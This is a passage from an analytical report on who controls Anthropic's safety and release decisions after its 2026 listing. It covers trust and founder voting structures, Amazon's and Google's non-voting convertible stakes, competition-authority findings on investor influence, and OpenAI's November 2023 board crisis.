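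In both versions, outside investors need the founders' support to override the trust. Holders of 61% of the vote can block a measure that needs 85%, and a procedure that combines founders' and employees' votes would not give outsiders control either. The override now looks more like a way for Anthropic's own people to overrule the trust than a protection for investors. Trustees who know this may be reluctant to oppose the founders when the staff would side with the founders.

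KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if the trust's Class T stock passed to someone who did not share that purpose. But the directors would no longer answer to a body whose main task was to protect it.

Several agreements that could settle these questions were still private in early October 2026:

- The trust agreement governs the trustees and probably contains the conditions for dissolving the trust.
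- The voting agreement, to which the trust is a party, may commit the trustees to choosing directors in a particular way.
- The investors' rights agreement probably gave extra powers to the director elected by preferred shareholders.

loops thought that Anthropic might publish the trust and voting agreements as part of the listing. Earlier versions of the charter show why such documents matter. They required certain decisions to have the support of either 61% of the directors or the preferred shareholders' director, and the list of those decisions was in a private agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so four trust directors could not have met the requirement alone. Without the list, the public could not tell whether it included training or releasing a model.

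### A disputed release

Suppose safety tests on a new model give worrying results. Anthropic's executives believe their safeguards are good enough and want to release the model, but some directors want to wait.

The executives decide first, because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders include the chief executive, president, chief science officer and chief compute officer, so some of them would probably help make the decision.

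The board's safety and risk committee could examine it next. Both members KSL names, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold seats belonging to the trust. Narasimhan has also overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, in an industry where regulators can refuse a product. OpenAI's equivalent committee can halt releases. Unless Anthropic's board has given its committee a similar power, the two members would need two more votes on a full board of seven to stop a release.

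If the trust's three directors want to delay a release and the three whom the founders can choose want to go ahead, the seventh director decides. The trustees could replace any of their own three who supported the release, but they would need the nominating committee's consent to replace the seventh. Acting alone, they could be sure of only three votes for delay.

A board majority could go further and dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023 that the trust cannot do this itself. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman that year, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors that the same could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic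 about the trust's design, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen there. On a full board today, the trust's three directors would need the vote of the seventh director or one of the founders' choices to form a majority.

The trustees would also need to find out about the test results in time. They have a broad right to request information, although Anthropic can withhold some of it to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. That right is less useful if nobody tells them there is something to ask about. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but this requirement may not cover an ordinary release, in which customers use the model while Anthropic keeps it.

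The trustees might also find it difficult to judge the results. One of the first five, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. The four serving in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They may be good at judging whether executives are being candid, but would probably rely on others to explain the technical evidence. Anthropic says the trust's role includes advising the board and executives, so the trustees could still argue for a delay without forcing one.

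The trustees have no financial interest in the release, but the directors they elect may have one. Hastings has restricted stock units covering 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, and Liddell proposed to buy $3 million. These sums are small beside the founders' stakes, and the fund's money is for charity, but the trust's appointees are still not fully independent of Anthropic's share price.

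An outside investor who wanted to stop the release would have few ways to intervene:

- **Voting.** The investor could propose a resolution or support different candidates for the three seats outside the trust's group, but the founders could defeat both.
- **Buying the company.** A bidder would need the cooperation of the founders or the board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, notes that a public benefit corporation's directors can consider more than price when they receive a high offer.
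- **Going to court.** The trust agreement allows groups of stockholders to enforce the trust if they have held enough stock for long enough. Investors could accuse the trustees of neglecting safety, but they could also accuse them of neglecting shareholders, because the trust's purpose covers both. A lawsuit would probably take too long to stop an imminent release.
- **Withholding money.** This threat would have little immediate force, because Anthropic already had ample cash and the listing brought in more.

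If the founders want to delay the model and investors want it released, the founders can defeat the investors' resolutions and keep the directors they chose in three board seats. To force a release, investors would have to win over the trust's three directors and at least one more. The structure therefore protects cautious founders from impatient shareholders much better than it protects the public from founders who are too willing to take risks.

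In such a dispute, the founders might still release the model because Anthropic needs investors' money, even though no shareholder could make them. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by thezvi's estimate, and a long delay would make those bills harder to pay.

### When the Class F share expires

The founders' special voting power has no fixed end date. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the Class F share begins to expire, and Anthropic takes it back without paying for it after a further 450 days. The process lasts about 18 months and begins only after at least five of the original seven founders are no longer eligible. The Straits Times reports that founders' successors also count toward the minimum,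 which could delay expiry further. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the share's power.

Class A holders would then decide general shareholder matters and elect the three directors outside the trust's group, giving public investors real voting power for the first time. They still could not elect a majority of the board, because the Class T share does not expire and the trust would keep its seats.

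The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If each group contained one of the three directors elected by Class A holders, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three. KSL notes that companies once used such boards to resist hostile takeovers, but that most large American companies now elect every director each year.

thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That depends partly on who controls the nominating committee by then, if its consent is still necessary for the seventh director. It also depends on how shareholders can change the trust. The employees' Class E stock expires with the Class F share, so founders and employees could no longer overrule the trustees with those special votes. If a supermajority of stockholders could still do so, the votes would have to come from Class A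 holders. Outside investors might then be able to remove the trust without the founders' support, a power they do not have while the Class F share exists.

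## Convertible claims and when conversion brings votes

Whether convertible notes give investors more control over time depends on the stock the notes convert into. Amazon's and Google's Anthropic notes convert into non-voting stock. Together the two companies own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot vote for any of its directors.

Four separate events can change an investor's votes, or the weight of those votes, and they are easy to confuse.

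| Event | Example at Anthropic | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|
| A note becomes stock | Amazon exchanges notes for non-voting stock | None |
| Preferred stock becomes common stock at a listing | Venture investors receive Class A stock | They have ordinary votes but lose their reserved board seat |
| Non-voting stock changes hands | Amazon sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer | The buyer gains one vote per share |
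| A founder share expires | The Class F share ends | Each Class A vote roughly doubles in weight |

The second event reduced investors' power at Anthropic, as it usually does in venture-backed companies. Asianet Newsable reported that the investment firm ICONIQ Capital owned about $17 billion of Anthropic stock before the listing. At the offer price, a stake of that size is about 205 million shares. If they are all Class A shares, they carry about 1.3% of the vote on general shareholder matters, which gives much less influence than the reserved seat investors lost on the seven-member board.

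The fourth event would benefit public investors most. Class A holders together now cast 49.9% of the general vote and would cast all of it if the founders' share expired. That expiry depends on how many founders remain eligible, and no investor can trigger it by converting a note.

### What Amazon and Google bought

Amazon lent Anthropic $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024 through convertible notes, according to Infobae. It added $5 billion in 2026 and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Google invested $2 billion in 2023 and later another $10 billion, with up to $30 billion to follow. Infobae dates Google's $10 billion to 2024, but *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $40 billion commitment made in April 2026, with $10 billion due immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. The 2026 date seems more likely, since the $10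 billion and $30 billion add up to the full commitment.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reported conversion prices | About $2.09 or $5.05 a share | About $2.09 or $5.05 a share |
| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
| Class N shares after the listing | 1.92 billion | 1.79 billion |
| Share of all Anthropic stock | 14.7% | 13.7% |

The share counts come from Clubic and the percentages from Asianet Newsable. Both describe an amended filing from just before Anthropic set its final price. Anthropic then sold more shares than planned, and the final prospectus put Amazon's holding at 14.6%.

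The conversion price depends on the year of the investment. A $1,000 note that converts at $2.09 becomes about 478 shares, worth roughly $39,700 at the offer price of $83. At $5.05, the same note becomes 198 shares worth about $16,400. The right to repayment, which normally protects a noteholder, has almost no value here because Anthropic's share price would have to fall from $83 to about $5 before repayment was worth more than conversion, even for the notes with the higher conversion price. Amazon therefore benefits from Anthropic's growth as a shareholder would, whether or not it converts.

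Some of Amazon's notes became stock well before the listing. Nolan reports that in spring 2026 Amazon valued its position at $74.2 billion, made up of $42.2 billion in notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Amazon's quarterly report shows its $8 billion of notes from 2023 to 2025 converting into that preferred stock. At the listing, Amazon exchanged preferred stock and more of its notes for Class N common stock. Amazon did not gain a vote in the election of directors at any stage. NDTV Profit reports that it has no board seat or observer either.

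For its latest purchase, Google used its full option to buy $10 billion of Class N stock at the offer price of $83 a share. In exchange, the value of notes that Anthropic could still issue to Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google therefore got stock immediately, but gave up the right to lend the same money and decide later whether to convert.

### How a 12% cap fits with a 14.7% holding

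If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of Anthropic. It stopped well short of that because, the filing says, it "has elected not to waive" its ownership cap. However, Amazon already owns more than 14% of the company, which is above the 12% cap.

One possible explanation is that the cap covers only stock obtained by converting notes, and Amazon also holds other stock. Clubic, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the cap as a limit on conversions. But Amazon's preferred stock also came from notes, so this explanation works only if the contract excludes conversions made before the listing.

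The cap may instead use a larger share count. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.6% of the 13.22 billion outstanding after the listing. The personal finance site Financer.com counts about 18.14 billion by including employees' options and other shares that Anthropic has promised to issue, which would put Amazon's stake at 10.6%. If the contract counts some of the promised shares but not all of them, the total could be 16 billion, and Amazon would be right at its 12% cap. This explanation fits the numbers better, though only the text of the notes could confirm it.

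The reasons for choosing 12% and 14.99% can also only be inferred. Google's cap is just under 15%, a threshold in several areas of law. Delaware restricts some mergers with a shareholder that owns 15% or more of a company's voting stock, and Britain's competition authority may examine holdings of that size. The stock Google holds has no votes, so these rules might not apply to it, but a company already facing antitrust cases could still want to stay below 15%.

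No obvious legal threshold explains Amazon's 12%, which may just be the number the two companies agreed on. Full conversion would have taken Amazon past 20%, where American accounting rules presume that an investor has significant influence, although that presumption is also based on voting stock.

The wording about the waiver suggests that the cap was not mainly meant to protect Anthropic from Amazon, since Amazon could set it aside. Clubic adds that Amazon has promised to keep the cap, which would make it firmer, but how much firmer depends on who can enforce the promise.

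The cap may also delay conversion without preventing it. If it limits only what Amazon owns at any one time, Amazon could sell some shares, fall below the cap and convert more notes. By repeating this, it could eventually convert all its notes and sell all the stock. The buyers of its 3.48 billion shares would then have votes, although Amazon still would not.

The unconverted notes also make Amazon's financial stake larger than its 14.6% holding. If a delayed model cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, or $8.30, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on the shares it owns, or about $29 billion counting the shares it could obtain from its notes.

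### Why a rising share price produced a loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first half of 2026, although its operating loss was $693 million. thezvi attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and related contracts. Anthropic has recorded $113.2 billion in such charges since its founding.

A company records a convertible note as a liability because it owes the holder either money or shares. If the company records the note at its current value, the liability grows when the share price rises. Suppose an investor lends $10 million and can convert at $5 a share, a claim to 2 million shares. When the share price is $25, the claim is worth $50 million. If the price rises to $60, the claim is worth $120 million, and the company records a loss of $70 million.

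When the investor converts, the company issues 2 million new shares and removes the liability from its accounts, without paying anyone that $70 million. Similarly, Anthropic had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and $131.8 billion at the end of September, even though it reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, according to The Tech Portal.

The charges still reflect a real cost to the other shareholders. In the example, the company has given up shares worth $120 million for $10 million in cash, and everyone else owns a smaller part of it. thezvi suggests treating the notes as already converted and counting the extra shares. This is a sensible way to value the company because it avoids counting the same cost twice, as a loss and as dilution. It would be a misleading way to count votes, since Amazon's notes carry no votes now and the shares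 they convert into would carry none either.

Amazon reported $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nolan. Of that, $12.3 billion came from marking up its holdings after a funding round.

Losses of this kind would be a problem in a contract that gave investors more control after poor financial results. Some of the venture contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied gave investors extra board seats if a company's net worth fell too low. At a company with large convertible notes, a rising share price could trigger such a clause by increasing the company's liabilities, and investors would then gain control because the company had succeeded.

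### How many votes the Class N stock could carry

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. This is the only kind of conversion at Anthropic that creates new votes, and they go to the third party rather than to the investor who financed the company.

Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon owns 33.9% of the Class N stock and Google 31.6%. Dividing Clubic's counts of their shares by these percentages gives a total of about 5.66 billion Class N shares. The final price was higher than expected, so the companies in the private placement received slightly fewer shares for their $26 billion, which lowers the total to about 5.63 billion. Subtracting that from the 13.22 billion shares outstanding leaves about 7.59 billion Class A shares. Dario Amodei's roughly 242 million shares are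 3.2% of the Class A stock, according to Financial Express, which implies a similar total of about 7.56 billion.

If every Class N holder sold to unaffiliated buyers, all 13.22 billion shares would be Class A. The buyers of Amazon's stock would own 14.6% of them. Class A stock carries 49.9% of the general vote while the founders' share exists, so these buyers would cast

14.6% × 49.9% = 7.3%.

The earlier figure of 14.7% gives the same result after rounding. Once the Class F share expired, the same stock would carry its full 14.6%.

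If Amazon sold while the other Class N holders kept their stock, its former shares would be part of a smaller voting class, so each would carry a larger percentage of the vote.

| What happens | Votes of Amazon's former shares while Class F exists | Votes after Class F expires |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon keeps its stock | 0% | 0% |
| Every Class N holder sells | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Only Amazon sells | About 10% | About 20% |
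| Amazon converts all its notes, then every holder sells | About 12% | About 24% |

None of these sales would give outside investors a majority while the founders' share exists, because that share always carries 50.1% of the vote. Selling all the Class N stock would reduce the founders' combined vote only from about 61% to about 56%, because their ordinary shares would be a smaller part of the total.

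The votes would also be spread among many buyers, unless one bought Amazon's entire stake. A pension fund that bought a small part of it would have no special reason to agree with Amazon about when to release a model. Amazon must wait six months to a year before it can sell its existing stock. The $26 billion of stock from the private placement has no such lock-up, although securities law restricts its resale. If its holders sold all of it, the buyers would have about 2% of the general vote.

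These sales could matter more after the founders' share expires, because 85% of the voting power can reportedly override the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Suppose that rule still exists then and counts only Class A votes. The founders' ordinary shares now make up about 22% of the Class A stock. If the founders kept those shares and nobody sold any Class N stock, other investors would have about 78% of the vote, too little to override the trust without the founders. If all the Class N stock had become Class A, the founders would have about 13% and other investors about 87%, so the other investors could override the trust if almost all of them agreed.

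That calculation probably overstates how long the founders could protect the trust. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, so they might own much less by the time the Class F share expired. Amazon could also affect the outcome without voting, because outside investors cannot vote against the trust with any Class N shares that Amazon keeps.

### Money with conditions attached

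An investor without votes can still make its funding conditional on what the company does. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments tied to computing-capacity milestones. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic must meet the milestones, but capefearadvisors, drawing on Amazon's own report, describes them as deliveries of computing power by Amazon. capefearadvisors also reports that the financing expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing.

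A long pause in training for safety reasons could delay the next instalment if Anthropic must show that it is using more capacity, but it need not affect the money if Amazon only has to deliver the capacity. No milestone refers to the release of a particular model in either case, and Anthropic's cash would cover the whole $15 billion several times over.

OpenAI accepted investment terms that depended on whether it changed its legal structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investment would reportedly turn into debt if OpenAI failed to restructure within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a further investment of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion. That total would reportedly fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

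The 2024 terms work in the opposite direction from a usual convertible note, which begins as debt and becomes stock. Neither those terms nor SoftBank's condition gave investors a vote on the restructuring, but both attached a financial cost to refusing it.

The timing is consistent with pressure from SoftBank. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline and a year before the deadline in the 2024 round. SoftBank's condition was also stronger, because it applied to money OpenAI had not yet received. OpenAI could have repaid $6.6 billion of debt with money from later investors, if they were willing to invest under the old structure.

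Both threats grew weaker as OpenAI became more valuable. The restructuring valued the company at about $500 billion, roughly three times the valuation in the 2024 round. An investor from that round would have been worse off taking back its original sum than keeping its stake. SoftBank had the right to invest at a $300 billion valuation, so withholding half the money would have meant giving up shares at a large discount. Investors in that position have good reason to extend a deadline. But OpenAI's executives could not be certain of an extension, and in early 2025 investors had much less to gain from waiving the condition.

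Management also wanted the change. Reports that OpenAI planned to restructure appeared in September 2024, before that year's round had closed, so the investors may have written an existing plan into their contract. With many willing investors, OpenAI could have resisted a condition its executives strongly opposed. The condition may even have helped the executives, who could tell the nonprofit's directors and the attorneys general that refusing the change would cost the company billions of dollars.

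However, OpenAI wanted to issue ordinary stock largely because large investors preferred to buy it. Even if its executives proposed the restructuring, they may have done so because they expected investors to demand it.

OpenAI gave up its proposal to end the nonprofit's control but still removed the profit caps and issued ordinary stock, and SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025. The investors' conditions therefore help explain why OpenAI removed the caps and why it did so in 2025, but not why it tried to end the nonprofit's control, because SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit kept control.

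## What competition authorities found about influence without votes

Investors' terms are mostly in private contracts, but competition authorities can demand to see them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this power to examine Microsoft, Amazon and Google's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were investigating threats to competition, not who could stop a dangerous model, but they read internal documents that showed how investors without votes could affect a developer's choices.

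### The legal test in Britain

British merger law applies when two businesses come under common ownership or control, and it recognises three levels of control. The highest, a *controlling interest*, is outright voting control. An investor with *de facto control* can determine a company's policy without outright voting control. An investor with *material influence*, the lowest level, can affect that policy but not dictate it. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategic direction. The release of a new model would probably count, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) would be concerned with its effect on competitors and customers.

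Material influence can come from votes, board seats, supply contracts or loans. A lender might have material influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the borrower dropped a plan. A supplier of computing power might have it if an AI developer depended heavily enough on that supplier. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA set out this dependency test in a case about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, and accepted that Microsoft lacked material influence.

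The CMA must also show that the deal is big enough in the UK. In the two Anthropic cases, it had to show either that Anthropic's UK turnover was above £70 million or that the two companies together supplied at least 25% of a product or service there. The CMA normally has four months to act after a completed deal becomes known. It can therefore close a case because the investor has too little influence, the developer sells too little in the UK, or the investor gained its influence too long ago.

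| | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | September 2024 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
| Level of control at issue | Material influence | Material influence | A rise from material influence to de facto control |
| Finding on influence | None reached | No material influence | A high degree of material influence, but not de facto control |
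| Why the case ended | Anthropic's UK business was too small | Google had too little influence | Microsoft's level of control had not risen since 2019 |

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by then, all through convertible notes. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) also describes Amazon's right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA redacted other rights from the published text at the companies' request. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* describes one of them, which required Anthropic to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. A rival bidder might hesitate to prepare an offer that Amazon would have time to beat.

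Amazon denied that it had material influence. The CMA thought that consultation rights and computing contracts could contribute to such influence, but it did not decide whether they had, because Anthropic met neither of the size tests. The decision is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence. A developer with UK sales of £60 million could do everything its investor asked and still fall below the turnover threshold. That threshold makes some sense for competition, since a company with few customers can usually do little harm to a market, but it is a poor guide to safety because a developer can train a dangerous model before it sells much.

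The CMA did reach a conclusion about Google, which held non-voting shares as well as convertible notes. Google had no board seat, but a side letter first signed in October 2022 gave it consultation rights much like Amazon's. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), officials also asked whether any trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked at Google, and Anthropic knew of none who had.

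The CMA noted that other Anthropic investors had the same or similar consultation rights, which made Google's less distinctive. Google's contracts to supply computing power and sell Anthropic's models were not exclusive. Officials also searched many internal documents for signs that Google had other influence, and concluded that it did not have material influence.

The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic welcomed the result and described itself as an independent company. The Google decision supports its claim of independence better than the Amazon decision, but only with respect to Google and only as of November 2024, before Google made its largest investments in Anthropic.

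### Microsoft at OpenAI

The CMA opened its Microsoft case in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The admission carried little risk, because the CMA was too late to review influence acquired that year. OpenAI first told officials that Microsoft had no material influence. In September 2024, when OpenAI wanted looser terms from Microsoft, it described Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. Both companies had reasons to describe the relationship as they did, so the internal documents are better evidence than their submissions.

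Microsoft's formal rights shrank as its investment grew. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did. The 2023 agreement, which came with a further $10 billion, dropped that right. Microsoft kept the kind of vetoes that financial investors normally have. Even so, the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports cases in which Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

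One of those ordinary investor protections may have given Microsoft influence over an unrelated matter. OpenAI claimed that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over the planned restructuring to gain influence on another matter, which is redacted in the published text. The CMA thought that the way Microsoft may have used this right was consistent with a high degree of influence. An investor whose consent a restructuring requires can ask for something unrelated in return, possibly including an earlier release. A protective provision may therefore give its holder some bargaining power over actions that it does not list.

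Microsoft had further leverage as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power for years while OpenAI's needs grew quickly. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published text does not establish that Microsoft blocked it.

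OpenAI also sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors and other sources of computing power. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's support for him, including its offer of jobs, might have been necessary for his return, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also pressured the board. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events.

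The timing of the decision may have affected its outcome. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, shows that nearly 15 months passed between the first call for comments and the decision. Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it had relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. The CMA gave particular weight to such changes when it found no de facto control, and did not say what it would have concluded without them.

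None of this establishes that Microsoft influenced a safety decision. The CMA found that OpenAI chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. Its published decision mentions safety only once, in OpenAI's claim that it alone decided how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. The CMA had no reason to test that claim closely, and it did not discuss the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board.

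### Channels of influence in the American study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law or showing that an investor's influence meets a threshold. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) does not assess whether any of the deals was illegal. It hides or combines many details to protect confidential information, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding concerns. The commissioners voted to release the report, but Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

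In its orders, the FTC asked how each investor took part in decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products. That is close to asking who can hold back a model, but none of the five requests mentioned safety. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from the terms the two authorities found.

| Channel | What the authorities found | Possible effect on a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
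| Consultation rights | Amazon and Google could advise Anthropic's managers | An investor can argue about a release, but the managers can ignore it |
| Advance notice | At least one investor learned early of important decisions | The investor can object before outsiders know there is a dispute |
| Exclusive supply | OpenAI had to get its computing power from Microsoft | The supplier could slow training or demand something in return for more capacity |
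| Revenue shares | Investors received income from sales of the developer's models | A delay costs the investor money straight away |
| Spending commitments | Developers promised to spend billions on the investor's cloud | The developer may have to pay for capacity it does not use during a pause |
| Technical access | Some investors could use the developer's models and methods, and in at least one partnership staff worked inside the other company | The investor may know a model well, and might continue work that the developer has halted |

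At least one contract barred the developer from offering a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Such a *parity clause* protects the cloud company's sales, but it could hinder a cautious release. A developer might want to try a risky model on a few of its own customers first, so that it can watch how they use the model. A strict parity clause would require it to offer the model through the partner too. If the partner could also refuse to list the model, the partner would have something close to a veto over release, though one written for commercial reasons. The FTC did not publish the clause or any exceptions for safety.

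The spending commitments return much of the money to the investor, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google invested about $2.55 billion, and Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company wrote that if its partner failed to pay, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself. This arrangement fits well with Hart's explanation of why some investors accept no votes, because an investor that gets most of its money back as a supplier needs control less.

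### Anthropic's dependence in 2026

Anthropic must now spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, more than 27 times the commitment in the FTC's report. Amazon has invested or promised up to $33 billion in Anthropic, less than a third of that amount. The spending commitment makes Anthropic dependent on Amazon for computing power, but it also makes Anthropic a customer that Amazon would not want to lose.

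Anthropic has several suppliers besides Amazon. If thezvi's estimate of roughly $800 billion in computing commitments includes the Amazon contract, Amazon accounts for about 14% of the total. Anthropic's cash at the end of September would have covered the whole Amazon commitment, but only about a sixth of the total.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Those sales reportedly brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and about 44% over the first nine months, so the share must have fallen in the third quarter. It would have been about 40% if that quarter's revenue matched the first half's, and lower if it was less. Anthropic seems to be growing less dependent on these sellers, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

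### What a supplier could do about a risky model

If Anthropic wanted to delay a model that Amazon wanted released, Amazon could not vote out the directors, but it could be slow to provide extra capacity or less willing to renegotiate a contract. It may not need to threaten anything, because a delay could already be expensive for Anthropic. If the $110 billion were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe Amazon about $920 million a month, and a three-month pause that left all this capacity idle would waste nearly $2.8 billion. The loss would probably be far smaller, because Anthropic could use much of the capacity to run its existing models or test the new one.

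A supplier could also be the cautious party. Amazon might refuse to sell a model it thought too dangerous, or refuse to provide computing power for the next training run. Google could welcome a delay because it sells competing models, as the FTC notes all three cloud companies do. A delay would reduce the value of Google's stake in Anthropic, but Google might gain Anthropic's customers.

Having several suppliers weakens each of these powers. If the three clouds sold equal amounts, each would account for about 15% of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic could continue to sell through the other two and directly. A developer in that position can better resist an investor who wants a hasty release, but it can also ignore one who asks for restraint, since the investor's competitor may be willing to host the model. Whether this independence improves safety depends on how careful the developer is.

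Switching suppliers takes time, however. FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so. A developer that changes to another kind of AI chip must also rewrite the software that interacts directly with the new chip. A supplier could therefore delay a training run that relies on its chips, even if the developer could replace that supplier within a year or two.

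Competition also doesn't remove the suppliers' shared preference for new releases. Each earns more when customers use more computing power, and a popular new model usually increases that use. A developer that postponed a release could use the rivalry between Amazon and Google to negotiate prices and delivery dates, but it would still owe both of them money while it waited.

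## What happened when safety decisions cost money

Investors, suppliers and staff can all put pressure on a developer, but much of it is invisible from outside. The clearest evidence comes from the few occasions when a safety decision put someone's money at risk and the public could see what happened next. The best known is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, though people still dispute whether safety was the reason.

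### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The nonprofit controlled the business, so any four members could dismiss Altman without consulting investors.

Microsoft may have had a say over some releases. Shortly before the crisis, OpenAI wrote that its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Microsoft's description of the board did not go that far. Even on OpenAI's account, the board had no authority over training, and it had no role in choosing OpenAI's chief executive.

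| Date | OpenAI's directors | Staff, investors and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Dismiss Altman, remove Brockman as chair and make Mira Murati interim chief executive | Brockman resigns |
| Saturday 18 November | Discuss Altman's possible return | Investors press for him to come back |
| Sunday 19 November | Fail to reach a deal and replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch | Microsoft offers to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group |
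| Monday 20 November | Remain in office, though Sutskever says he regrets his part | About 700 of 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft |
| Tuesday 21 November | Agree that Altman will return under a new board | Altman and Brockman drop their plans to join Microsoft |

None of Altman's supporters had a legal right to reverse his dismissal. Some investors reportedly looked into suing the directors, but they had all signed an agreement that put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their returns. The employees had no votes either, but they could leave, and Microsoft made that much easier by promising them jobs at the same pay.

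Many OpenAI employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their stock to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier in the year. Sam Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors nearly wiped out the for-profit company and its investors.

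The share sale cannot explain everything. Staff could admire Altman, or distrust directors who had told them very little, whether or not they owned stock. According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. People who had spent years building the company had reason to object even if they expected no payout.

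In the settlement, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman got his job back but did not at first regain his board seat, and he agreed to an investigation into what had happened. Microsoft received only an observer's seat.

Microsoft, the other investors and the staff therefore got the chief executive they wanted, but the nonprofit kept the legal power to dismiss him again. In the earlier example about a release, investors offered the decision-maker money to change course. Microsoft did not need to offer the directors anything, because if it had hired most of OpenAI's staff, the directors would have controlled a company with few people left to run it.

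### Whether safety was the cause

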